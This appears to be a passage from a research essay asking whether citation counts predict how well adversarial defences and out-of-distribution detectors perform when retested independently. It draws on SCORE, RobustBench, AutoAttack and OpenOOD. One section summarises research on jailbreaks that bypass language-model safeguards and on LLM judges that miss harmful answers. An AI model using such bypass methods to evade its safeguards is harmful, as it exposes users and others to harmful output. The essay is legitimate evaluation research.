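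The largest recent body of evidence comes from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. It sampled claims from 3,900 social and behavioural science papers and published its main results in April 2026. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) report replications for 164 of these papers, and 49.3% succeeded by the usual standard of a significant result in the same direction. The typical effect was a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications.

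Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions of successful replication, and the share of papers that replicated ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The definitions often disagreed about individual papers, with a median correlation of 0.51 between pairs. Any comparison of citations between "replicated" and "failed" papers therefore depends partly on which definition the researchers choose.

SCORE compared three ways to check whether a result holds up: rerunning the same analysis on the same data, trying other reasonable analyses on those data, and testing the claim on new data. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo et al., 2026) found only weak correlations among the three (0.30, -0.04 and -0.23), although the way SCORE selected claims probably distorts one of these. Similarly, a method's code may run perfectly and return the published score even if the method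 doesn't perform well on new data or against a new attack.

The three measures correlated even more weakly with other possible signs of credibility. Ignoring direction, the median correlation was 0.08, with a range of 0.01 to 0.55. A correlation of 0.08 is almost no help in choosing between two papers. The abstract reports these signs only as a group and doesn't show whether citation counts were among them, so 0.08 can't serve as an estimate for citations.

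Human judgement did better than any of these shortcuts. The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that coordinated SCORE's sampling and replications, reports in *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) that two groups of human forecasters predicted the replication results with success rates of 76% and 78% on their best measures. None of three automated systems was consistently effective. Some published papers evidently contain clues to whether their results will hold up, even if citation counts don't reflect them.

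### Measuring agreement between two rankings

Replications usually end in success or failure, but an independent test of methods produces a ranking, so the natural way to compare it with citations is a rank correlation. Researchers mostly use Spearman's version. They rank the methods once by citations and once by performance, take the difference *d* between each method's two ranks, and calculate

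1 - 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² - 1))

where *n* is the number of methods and Σ*d*² is the sum of the squared differences. The formula assumes that no methods tie.

Suppose five invented detectors have these ranks:

| Detector | Rank by citations | Rank by performance | *d* | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | -2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 5 | -2 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

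The squared differences add up to 14, so the correlation is 1 - 84/120, or 0.30. This gives little support for citation counts as a predictor of performance. Five methods can be ranked in 120 ways, and 82 of those orderings give a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.30, so chance alone would produce such a result about 68% of the time.

With five methods, only a rank correlation of exactly 1 or -1 is significant at the 5% level. A correlation of 0.9 means that the two rankings differ only by a swap of two neighbouring methods. Its two-sided p-value is still 0.083, because 10 of the 120 possible orderings are at least that close to perfect agreement or perfect reversal.

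Larger comparisons can detect weaker relationships. Researchers need about 30 methods for an 80% chance of a significant result if the true correlation is 0.5, and about 90 if it is 0.3. Bouman and colleagues' test of 32 anomaly detection algorithms could therefore detect a strong relationship but might easily miss a weak one.

### What a fair test of methods needs

Researchers should count citations only up to the date of the retest, because a public test can affect later citations. A well-known comparison may bring the winning detector more users and citations, and reduce them for detectors that do badly. Counting citations years afterwards would then make them look like a better predictor than they were when somebody had to choose a baseline.

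The test also has to allow for field and for age, because older methods tend to have more citations but perform worse. One solution is to rank methods only against others from the same year that do the same task. Another is a partial correlation, which estimates how citations and performance would relate among methods of the same age. If *x* is the correlation between citations and performance, *y* the correlation between citations and age, and *z* the correlation between performance and age, the partial correlation is

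(*x* - *yz*)/√((1 - *y*²)(1 - *z*²))

Suppose citations and performance correlate at -0.2, so that more cited methods seem slightly worse. If a method's age correlates with its citations at *y* = 0.7 and with its performance at *z* = -0.6, the partial correlation between citations and performance, controlling for age, is 0.22/0.57, or about 0.39. Among methods of the same age, the more cited ones would tend to perform better.

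Citations that criticise a paper need a separate count. In psychology they make little difference to the total, since Clark and colleagues cite estimates that only 3% to 12% of the citations after a failed replication are negative. The share could be much larger for safety methods, because anyone who publishes an attack on a defence has to cite the defence. Researchers who can't classify every citation could at least check a random sample for each method.

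The hardest problem may be choosing which methods to retest. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* simulates how a scientific community chooses what to replicate, and treats a finding as a likely candidate only if it is in roughly the top tenth by citations. Citations in psychology are so uneven that nearly 40% of articles get five or fewer within three years. If researchers also choose methods to retest by citation count, they will learn almost nothing about the rarely cited ones.

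The bias is worse if the few obscure methods that researchers retest are ones that already looked good. Suppose half of famous methods and half of obscure ones work. If a team retests every famous method but only the obscure ones that work, famous methods will seem more likely to fail. The opposite bias is also possible. Methods with public code are easier to retest, and *Position: Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026) reports that papers with code at five leading AI conferences average more than twice as many citations as those without.

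Highly cited studies are not always retested either. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* identified 89 highly cited clinical studies and found suitable replications for only 24 of them.

A random sample of all the methods published in certain years and venues would avoid most of this bias, if the team could test the methods it drew. SCORE shows how difficult this is. Tyner and colleagues began with 1,500 eligible papers that matched the full sample's balance of disciplines, but researchers started replications for only 198, depending on feasibility and who was available. Psychology's share rose from about 25% of the eligible papers to 35% of the completed replications.

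Finally, the retest has to be accurate. Random error in the performance scores weakens the measured correlation. If half of the variation in those scores were noise, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.35. Testing each method on many datasets and repeating the training with different random starting points both reduce the noise.

### The nearest existing test

Biologists have come closest to running such a test. For *Sustained software development, not number of citations or journal choice...*, Gardner, Paterson and colleagues (2022) collected the accuracy rankings of 498 software tools from 68 publications. All 68 met the standard of neutrality that Boulesteix and her co-authors had proposed.

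The comparisons included different numbers of tools, so Gardner and colleagues converted each rank to a scale from 0 to 1, where the most accurate tool scores 1 and the least accurate scores 0. A tool in second place out of five would get 0.75. They averaged the scores of tools that appeared in several comparisons. They also ranked tools by citations in the same way within each comparison, so a program for aligning DNA sequences was compared only with other programs for that task.

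Accuracy did not correlate significantly with total citations, citations relative to direct rivals, or the reputation of the authors or journal. The best predictors came from GitHub, where many developers publish and update their code. Accuracy correlated at 0.22 with the number of changes to a tool's code and at 0.21 with the number of contributors. These correlations are weak, but with so many tools they are unlikely to be due to chance.

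The citation counts date from late 2020, after the comparisons had appeared, so they don't cleanly test whether citations predict accuracy. But if users had switched to the most accurate tools, the delay would have made citations track accuracy more closely, and citations still didn't track it. Age doesn't seem to have hidden a relationship either. Older tools had more citations but were neither more nor less accurate on the whole, so adjusting for age with a partial correlation would change little. Noise is a more serious concern, because many tools appeared in only a few comparisons, and the comparisons used different measures of accuracy.

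Gardner and colleagues' explanation resembles Newman's first-mover advantage. The first tool for a task looks novel enough for a prominent journal, and researchers keep citing it after later tools outperform it. Its ease of use may also contribute to its popularity.

No published study appears to have correlated citation counts with how well adversarial defences or anomaly detectors perform when retested. Among the closest work in AI, *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide* (2026) found that highly cited papers on AI in healthcare more often follow reproducible practices, which makes their results easier to check but doesn't show that the results hold up.

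*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) studied the influence and code quality of safety benchmarks for large language models. It found a rank correlation of only 0.47 between a measure of the benchmarks' popularity based on citations and one based on GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow. In a fair test of safety methods, performance might therefore be related differently to popularity among academics than to popularity among people who use the code.

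## Whether widely cited defences survive independent tests

Defences for image classifiers have an unusually long record of independent tests, much of it from four studies published between 2017 and 2020. None of them chose defences by citation count, but they show how often published defences fail. The failure rate limits what citations could predict, because if every defence in a group fails, the widely cited ones can't do better than the rest.

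### Four retests

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, retested ten ways of detecting adversarial examples from the first seven papers to propose such detectors. A detector only has to flag an altered image, not classify it correctly. Carlini and Wagner considered an attacker who didn't know the detector existed, one who knew how it was trained but had no copy of it, and one who knew everything about it.

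Even against the unaware attacker, six of the ten detectors did much worse than their papers had suggested. Against the fully informed attacker, five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

How well one of the detectors performed depended on whether the attacker knew about it. On MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of adversarial examples from an attacker who didn't know about it. An attacker who did know succeeded every time, and had to change the images only about 10% more than if there had been no detector. A paper that reported only the first result would be accurate but would make the detector look excellent.

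In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) retested defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading conference. They included all nine that were meant to withstand an attacker with full access to the model and had no mathematical proof, so the failures can't be explained by a choice of easy targets. Their attacks stayed within the limits set in each original paper, such as the largest change allowed to any pixel. Six defences failed completely, with robust accuracy between 0% and 9%, and a seventh failed partly. The two that did not fail were versions of adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples.

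Many researchers responded by testing their own defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences whose authors had tried such attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

Tramèr and colleagues then chose 13 recent defences from three leading conferences, each built on a different idea, and found that none was as robust as reported. In most cases, accuracy under attack fell to that of a comparable model without the defence. They contacted the team behind each defence. One team didn't reply, and the rest acknowledged that the attacks worked. Tramèr and colleagues add that these failures don't make the underlying ideas worthless, because other versions might improve robustness.

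Designing an attack for every new defence takes time and skill. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) offered a quicker test, AutoAttack, which runs four different attacks with settings fixed in advance. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. For one model, the strongest single attack left 20.4% of the images correctly classified, and the four together left 18.5%.

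Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on over 50 models from 35 papers. They measured lower robust accuracy than the papers reported in all but one case, where the two figures differed by 0.03 percentage points. Among the 49 models without random components, 13 scored more than 10 points below their reported figures, and eight scored more than 30 points below. Some authors didn't reply or couldn't supply a model or code, so the sample leaves out an unknown number of defences that might have done worse.

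The two 2020 studies disagree about how far testing can be automated. Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks always need tailoring by hand. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, and accept that a better attack could lower the defence's results further.

### Whether a paper's own score predicted the retest

Croce and Hein's results show how well a researcher who distrusted citation counts would have done by choosing the defence with the highest reported score instead. On CIFAR-10, they tested 25 models against changes of up to 8/255 to each colour value, or about 3% of the full range. The table below lists the five models with the highest reported scores, along with the adversarial training model that Madry, Makelov and colleagues introduced in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018).

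| Rank by reported score | Reported robust accuracy | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | Rank after the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.7% | 36.5% | 17 |
| 2 | 66.9% | 26.9% | 22 |
| 3 | 62.5% | 59.5% | 1 |
| 4 | 60.6% | 36.6% | 16 |
| 5 | 58.6% | 29.4% | 21 |
| 17 (Madry and colleagues) | 47.0% | 44.0% | 10 |

Across all 25 models, the rank correlation between reported and retested scores is 0.38, with a p-value of about 0.06. The median model lost about four points, but nine lost more than 11, including four of the five with the highest reported scores. Weak attacks had evidently inflated some of the highest scores.

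Sixteen of the models had reported higher robust accuracy than Madry and colleagues' model, but after the retest nine were still ahead of it and seven had fallen behind. A researcher who stuck with the famous older method, adversarial training, would have avoided seven weaker models but missed nine stronger ones. According to Croce and Hein, the most robust defences were variations on adversarial training or fine-tuned versions of it.

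### RobustBench

A one-off retest goes out of date as new defences appear. Croce and colleagues built RobustBench to keep an ongoing ranking, with AutoAttack as the standard test. They run the test themselves instead of relying on scores that authors submit.

RobustBench doesn't admit every defence. Many attacks rely on gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error. Some defences deprive attackers of useful gradients without making the model much more robust. Standard attacks then fail, and robust accuracy looks high. Athalye and colleagues found this problem in seven of their nine cases. To avoid it, RobustBench requires that a model:

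- has gradients that are generally not zero;
- always gives the same output for the same image;
- doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies an image.

These rules could exclude a good defence, and Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may bias the ranking. They consider reliable scores more important than complete coverage, but would relax the rules if someone found a dependable standard test for the excluded types of defence.

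Each RobustBench ranking fixes a dataset and the largest change an attacker may make. It lists each model's AutoAttack result and the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for that model. RobustBench also flags models whose robustness AutoAttack may have overestimated, so that the organisers and outsiders can try adaptive attacks on them.

In early 2021 the leading CIFAR-10 model had an accuracy of 92.23% on unaltered images and a robust accuracy of 66.56%. Its robust accuracy was more than 22 points above what Madry and colleagues' model, the best-known early version of adversarial training, had achieved under AutoAttack. Adversarial training was still competitive, since the runner-up came from a paper on the limits of that approach. Some of the progress came from extra training images, which the top two models both used and which Croce and colleagues say give a clear advantage.

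A ranking like this can also be slightly unfair to famous defences. Croce and colleagues note that researchers commonly test new attacks on the public models of two teams, one of them Madry and colleagues, and warn that some attacks may have become specialised for those models. The lowest known robust accuracy can only fall as more people attack a model, so a famous defence can look worse than an equally good one that few people have attacked.

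### Defensive distillation and adversarial training

Two well-known defences had very different results when outsiders retested them. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues introduced defensive distillation in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). Their method first trains a network normally and records the probabilities it assigns to each class. For a badly written 7, these might be 85% for "7", 10% for "1" and 5% split among the other digits. A second network of the same design is then trained on these probabilities instead of simple labels. This is meant to make the model's output change less when someone slightly alters the input.

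In reported tests, defensive distillation cut the success rate of attacks from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Eight months later, Carlini and Wagner (2016) reported in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* an attack that succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images, and concluded that a network with the defence was no more robust than an unprotected one.

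That same month, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the method also withstood another existing attack that their first paper hadn't used. Both findings can be true, since a defence may stop older attacks but fail against a newer one. In August, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) presented three more attacks that succeeded every time, with or without defensive distillation.

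Adversarial training works by attacking the model while it is learning. In the version from Madry and colleagues, training looks for the model settings θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [max over δ of ℓ(*x* + δ, *y*, θ)]

Here *x* is a training image, *y* is its correct label, and δ is a change no larger than an agreed limit. The loss, ℓ, increases as the model's answer gets worse. The inner part finds the most damaging change to each image, and the outer part adjusts the model to do as well as possible despite those changes. It is usually impossible to compute the worst change exactly, so training approximates it by attacking the images. If that attack is weak, the model may learn to resist only weak attacks.

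| | Defensive distillation | Adversarial training (Madry and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| First posted | November 2015 | June 2017 |
| Reported result on CIFAR-10 | Attacks succeed 5.11% of the time | 47.0% robust accuracy |
| Major retest | July 2016: attack succeeds on 96.4% of MNIST images | February 2018: 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
| Later result | August 2016: attacks succeed every time | 2020: 44.0% under AutoAttack |

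Both methods became famous. The 2018 survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* lists defensive distillation separately because of its popularity, although it could have gone under a broader heading. In March 2026, the website Paper Digest ranked Madry and colleagues' paper as the second most influential from ICLR 2018. Neither the listing nor the ranking is a citation count, and they date from eight years apart, so they don't show which method was more popular at any given time.

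The two defences don't fit neatly with any of the three views of citations. If researchers mainly cited what works, adversarial training should have become famous, but defensive distillation should not. Defensive distillation fits the sceptics' view better, since its near-perfect results attracted attention and then collapsed. But Madry and colleagues became at least as prominent without a spectacular claim, since their model failed on more than half of CIFAR-10 images under attack.

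Convenience may have helped defensive distillation become widely cited. It appeared when there were few alternatives, needs no change to the network's design, and avoids generating adversarial examples for training, a step that makes adversarial training slower. Madry and colleagues weren't the first to propose adversarial training, since Goodfellow and others had done so in 2014. Their paper is still famous partly because of custom, as anyone who tests a new attack on their public model has a reason to cite it.

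Two methods are too few to show which view is right in general, but they do rule out the simplest versions of both, since being widely cited neither guaranteed that a defence worked nor indicated that it would fail.

Adversarial training is harder to use as evidence that citations predict performance because its 2026 ranking came eight years after Athalye and colleagues' retest, and passing that retest may be one reason for its fame. Both methods faced a major retest about eight months after they first appeared, so a fair comparison would use the citations each collected in those eight months.

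### Citations after a published failure

Researchers kept citing defensive distillation for years after the 2016 attacks. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), which shares authors with the original paper, accepts that attackers can now evade the method and proposes a new version. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, reports that the method doesn't significantly improve robustness, but calls for research on how it performs against other attacks and with other models. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) explains both the training procedure and its failure.

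Papers continued to cite defensive distillation after critics published an attack on it, but the citation rate may still have fallen. A fall would be hard to measure because the attack came only eight months after the defence was published, which left little time for a citation trend to emerge.

The growth of the field could also hide a loss of interest in a failed defence. Suppose the number of papers published on adversarial examples doubles each year, while the share citing the defence halves. Its yearly citations would stay the same. Dividing them by the number of papers published that year would reveal the decline. This correction matters because the field had produced more than 3,000 papers by the time Croce and colleagues described RobustBench.

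Supporters of citation counts can reasonably object that a failed defence's total includes the papers that reported its failure. For example, *Non-Determinism in Neural Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) cites defensive distillation and reports that it gives no advantage against an improved attack.

Some citations are harder to classify as supporting or criticising a defence. *AI-Powered GUI Attack and Its Defensive Methods* (2020) calls defensive distillation a "powerful method" for increasing robustness, then reports Carlini and Wagner's finding that a distilled network was no more resistant to attack than an unprotected one.

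All six of these later works mention the attacks on defensive distillation. But they discuss the method in some detail, while many citing papers probably just name it in a list of earlier defences, so we can't use these six to estimate what share of the method's citations are critical.

The meaning of a defence's citation count depends heavily on what share of the citations report its failure. If a defence has 2,000 citations and 600 report its failure, the other 1,400 suggest that many people found it worth citing for another reason. If 1,800 report its failure, the count mostly reflects how well known that failure is.

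Removing critical citations would make the count a better guide to what researchers believe. It wouldn't help someone who looks only at the total, which is equally misleading whatever caused it. Researchers who make this correction also have to avoid discarding citations that support a defence. An attack paper may be trying to break Madry and colleagues' model, but if the model withstands the attack better than others, the citation is evidence in its favour.

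### Retesting defences for language models

Researchers could test image defences independently because they could agree on what a successful attack was, obtain the models, and afford to run many attacks. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that defences for language models are harder to define, build and evaluate than those for image models. Many of these language-model defences try to prevent jailbreaks, which are inputs that bypass a model's safeguards and get it to produce harmful content.

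An attack on an image classifier succeeds if a small enough change to the image produces the wrong label. RobustBench can compare models because every attacker faces the same limit on those changes. Somebody has to decide whether a jailbreak has produced a harmful answer. There is also no standard limit on what the attacker may write, so two teams may report success rates for quite different problems.

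Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues point out that this can unfairly favour defences that filter answers with a system similar to the judge, because the two may make the same mistakes. If ten harmful answers got past the filter and the judge missed nine of them, the paper would report one failure instead of ten. A retest with the same judge would repeat the error.

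Independent testers also have to check whether the model remains useful with the defence in place. A model that refuses every request would pass any test for harmful answers but be useless. A fixed set of labelled images gives a simple measure of how much a defence harms an image classifier, but a language model has so many uses that no single test covers them all.

According to Rando and colleagues, people still find more effective attacks on language models than automated methods do, so a fixed set of automated attacks is a less reliable minimum test for these models than AutoAttack was for image models.

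Even a well-designed retest may be impossible to repeat. Companies often keep their models closed and update them without notice. If an attack gets past a defence in March but fails in June, researchers can't tell whether the company improved the model, added a filter or blocked that particular attack. They may also be testing a whole product, with several defences around the model, when they want to test only one.

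Rando and colleagues respond to several objections. One is that newer models seem harder to attack than older ones, which suggests that defences are improving. They reply that typical attacks may now succeed less often while the strongest ones work about as well as before. Another objection is that research looks less tidy because the field has moved from artificial problems to real ones. They agree that real dangers are worth studying, but want researchers who aim at scientific understanding to work on narrower problems with clear measures of success.

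Outsiders may also have less reason to run retests. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, count over 50 image defences from leading venues that later researchers overcame with adaptive attacks. They doubt that the same will happen for language models. Even the smallest models in the benchmarks they discuss have more than 7 billion parameters, and current attacks are inefficient, so a serious attempt takes far more time and computing power. Many researchers will lack the resources or incentive to check others' defences.

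Later that year, in *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed twelve well-known defences for language models. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Schwinn and colleagues could still be right about the wider field, because few academic groups have resources comparable to those of this team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

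If retests become rare, citation counts will also reflect fewer failures. Later authors who cited defensive distillation could also report the attacks on it. Without such attacks, authors who cite a defence for a language model may have only its inventors' results to rely on.

Schwinn and colleagues suggest making independent tests easier to run and compare. They want more research on openly available models, shared rankings, and access to fixed versions of commercial models for a guaranteed period. They also recommend narrow tasks, such as stopping a model from using slurs, because slurs are much easier to detect than harm in general. They concede that a defence could do well on such a task and still fail against real attackers, who have to get past several layers of protection and may find a weakness the simplified test left out.

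## Whether well-known out-of-distribution detectors rank highest

Retesting an OOD detector is easier than retesting a defence, because the standard tests don't involve deliberate attempts to fool it. Many detectors are also easy to add to a trained classifier, so testers can run dozens of them on the same one. However, the detectors' ranking changes with the images and the classifier, so there is no clear ranking to compare with how well known they are.

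### From a classifier's outputs to a warning

For each image, a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit, which is higher the better the image seems to fit the class. The softmax function turns the logits *z*(1) to *z*(*K*) into probabilities that add up to 1:

*p*(*k*) = exp(*z*(*k*)) / [exp(*z*(1)) + ... + exp(*z*(*K*))]

Suppose a classifier is trained to recognize only huskies, malamutes (a very similar breed) and cats. For each photograph, it assigns a probability to each of the three classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector, maximum softmax probability, flags the photograph as out-of-distribution if the largest of these probabilities falls below a threshold.

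| Photograph | Husky logit | Malamute logit | Cat logit | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.96 | 4 |
| Husky | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0.50 | 6 |
| Car | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.79 | 2 |

A threshold of 0.9 passes the cat and flags the car, but it also flags the husky, an ordinary dog whose breed is hard to tell. No threshold would flag the car and pass the husky.

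In Hendrycks and Gimpel's own tests, the detector reached an AUROC of 96% for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and 90% for one trained on CIFAR-100. It reached only 61% when separating words in blogs from words in newspapers, using a model trained to label parts of speech in newspaper text. The probabilities themselves were misleading, since a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. The detector worked in that case only because real digits tended to score even higher.

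*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes their baseline as still "nontrivial to surpass". Almost anyone who writes about a problem is likely to cite the paper that named it, however well that paper's detector works.

### Dropping the softmax

The last column of the table gives a simpler score, the maximum logit, which correctly ranks the car as the most suspicious of the three. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. They therefore lose the information about how strongly an image resembles anything the classifier knows.

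Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, argued that this loss matters most when a classifier has hundreds of classes, many of them similar. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the two scores had nearly equal AUROCs, 90.08% for maximum softmax probability and 90.22% for maximum logit. On Places365, which has photographs of 365 kinds of scene, maximum softmax probability averaged 76.0% and maximum logit 85.8%. Much of that gain came from artificial images. Maximum logit raised the AUROC from 72% to 98% on computer-generated blobs, but only from 61% to 64% on photographs of unfamiliar kinds of scene.

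The maximum logit also beat more elaborate methods. On simulated street scenes containing out-of-place objects, it scored 89.3%, followed by maximum softmax probability at 87.7%. A method that runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off scored 69.9%, and one that tries to reconstruct the image and treats large errors as suspicious scored 66.1%. Hendrycks and colleagues presented the maximum logit as a strong baseline rather than a mathematical innovation, and thought researchers had failed to appreciate it because they tested on small datasets.

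The method's fame is hard to measure by citation counts, because researchers credit the method to different papers. Zhang and colleagues cite Hendrycks and colleagues for it, while *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) cites a 2022 paper on open-set recognition by Vaze and others.

Maximum logit has itself become a baseline. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025) call it the simplest and most powerful method, and propose a detector that combines the highest logit with several others. They report cutting a standard error rate by 6.73% compared with maximum logit, but by only 2.67% compared with other leading methods. The improvement would look larger to a reader who saw only the comparison with the well-known baseline.

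The older score, maximum softmax probability, does better on newer models such as CLIP. CLIP, made by OpenAI, classifies an image by comparing it with a written description of each class. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that on such models, maximum softmax probability with rescaled logits generally separates familiar from unfamiliar images better than maximum logit does. Its explanation is that softmax uses the logits of all the classes, while maximum logit uses only the largest.

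### Running the detectors under one protocol

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) created *OpenOOD* to replace incompatible comparisons. Some papers had reported results only on datasets where their method did well, and papers that used the same datasets might prepare the images differently. Yang and colleagues ran 35 methods on nine benchmarks, using one network design for each dataset and trying at most five values for each adjustable setting. They prioritized methods with public code and ran each method only once. Hendrycks was a co-author, so *OpenOOD*'s first test of his two detectors was not fully independent.

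Zhang and colleagues found worse problems when they prepared version 1.5. Some researchers had trained or tuned their detectors on the same unfamiliar images they later used for testing. This happened in the paper that introduced ODIN, a well-known detector from 2018. Two popular sets of test images also contained obvious traces of resizing, so a detector could succeed by spotting those traces.

Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 and added each detector to it. They tuned the detector's settings on images from 20 categories that don't appear in the test. The detector then scored ordinary CIFAR-10 images and two groups of unfamiliar ones. The "near" group contains other everyday objects, such as bottles and apples, while the "far" group contains digits, textures and scenes. The researchers removed 1,203 supposedly unfamiliar images that overlapped with CIFAR. They averaged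 the AUROC over the datasets in each group and repeated the training three times. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they used existing trained models and sorted the unfamiliar images into near and far by how well detectors did on them.

The table gives their results for eight detectors that need no retraining of the classifier.

| Detector | Conference year | What the score is based on | CIFAR-10, near | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
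|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 2017 | Highest class probability | 88.0% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| ODIN | 2018 | Class probability after rescaling the logits and slightly altering the image | 82.9% | 74.8% | 89.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 2018 | Distance from the typical internal features of each class | 84.2% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Energy | 2020 | All the logits combined | 87.6% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
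| ReAct | 2021 | Output after capping unusually strong internal signals | 87.1% | 77.4% | 93.7% |
| Maximum logit | 2022 | Highest logit | 87.5% | 76.5% | 89.6% |
| KNN | 2022 | Distance from the most similar training images | 90.6% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ASH | 2023 | Output after removing most internal signals | 75.3% | 78.2% | 95.7% |

ASH ranks first in both ImageNet columns and last on CIFAR-10. KNN ranks first on CIFAR-10 and second to last on near ImageNet images. Zhang and colleagues concluded that no method is best everywhere. Some of the differences are too small to matter. On CIFAR-10, maximum softmax probability, energy, ReAct and maximum logit score within one point of each other, and the standard deviations of their scores across training runs were 0.25 to 0.61 points.

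OpenOOD has ImageNet results for 19 detectors of this kind. Their rankings on near CIFAR-10 images and near ImageNet images have a rank correlation of only 0.28. Even within ImageNet, the near and far rankings correlate at just 0.42. The ranking carries over quite well to a similar task, though. When Zhang and colleagues used a 200-class subset of ImageNet and a smaller network, the near ranking correlated at 0.83 with the one for the full dataset.

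A detector's performance also depends on the type of network. ASH and ReAct, the two best detectors on a standard ImageNet network, did much worse on transformers, a newer design. Zhang and colleagues suspect that researchers tailored most detectors to the older networks.

A detector's rank can also depend on who runs the test. Outlier Exposure trains the classifier on examples of unfamiliar images so that it learns to be unsure about them. Its AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 images from similar unfamiliar ones was 76.4% in the first OpenOOD, from 2022, and 94.8% in version 1.5, where it beat every other detector in the main comparison. A related method, MCD, rose from 25.7%, far worse than guessing, to 91.0%. Yang and colleagues, who ran the first version, had warned that they hadn't tuned these methods for the unfamiliar training images they supplied. Zhang and colleagues used a different set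 of images for version 1.5. Comparing how well known the detectors were with their 2022 scores would have made Outlier Exposure look badly overrated.

The higher score may overstate how well Outlier Exposure works, though. Wang and colleagues also found that it did best on the standard small tests but struggled on larger ones. They attribute much of its success to an overlap between the unfamiliar images used in training and those in the test. Maximum logit and energy held up better on the larger tests. Vaze had helped introduce maximum logit to open-set recognition, so the result for that method also comes from one of its proponents.

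### Comparing rank with fame

Maximum softmax probability is the oldest baseline in regular use for this problem, and its rank among the 19 detectors depends heavily on the test. It ranks fifth on near images for CIFAR-10, second on near images for the 200-class ImageNet subset, and seventh on near images and fifteenth on far images for full ImageNet. Maximum logit beats it by more than four points on far images for full ImageNet and by less than half a point on near ones, but does not beat it on near images for CIFAR-10.

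The Mahalanobis detector is a clearer case of a prominent method that did badly. Yang and colleagues call it "classic", but it was among the four worst of the 19 detectors on both near and far out-of-distribution images for ImageNet. Hendrycks and colleagues had earlier tried it with 1,000 classes and got numerical errors each time.

A proper comparison would need each paper's citation count from before the retest, and neither OpenOOD paper gives citation counts.

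Newer detectors tended to rank higher on far ImageNet images, where the rank correlation between conference year and performance was 0.55. On near images the correlation was 0.05. Zhang and colleagues suggest that near detection improved more slowly partly because researchers had mainly designed and tested their methods on far images. If citations depended only on age, with older detectors cited more, the most cited detectors would tend to do worse on far images and about average on near ones.

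Few detectors share a year, so ranking each one only against others from its year doesn't help much. The largest group, from 2022, has six detectors, so a rank correlation among them would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level.

### One network, trained in 56 ways

A public ranking usually relies on one trained model per dataset. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested how far such a ranking can be trusted by running 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image network. All the versions had the same design and learned from ImageNet, but their training differed. Some trained on adversarial examples, some on blended or distorted images, and others with longer or more elaborate schedules. The tests used eight sets of unfamiliar images, which ranged from similar objects to handwritten digits and synthetic patterns.

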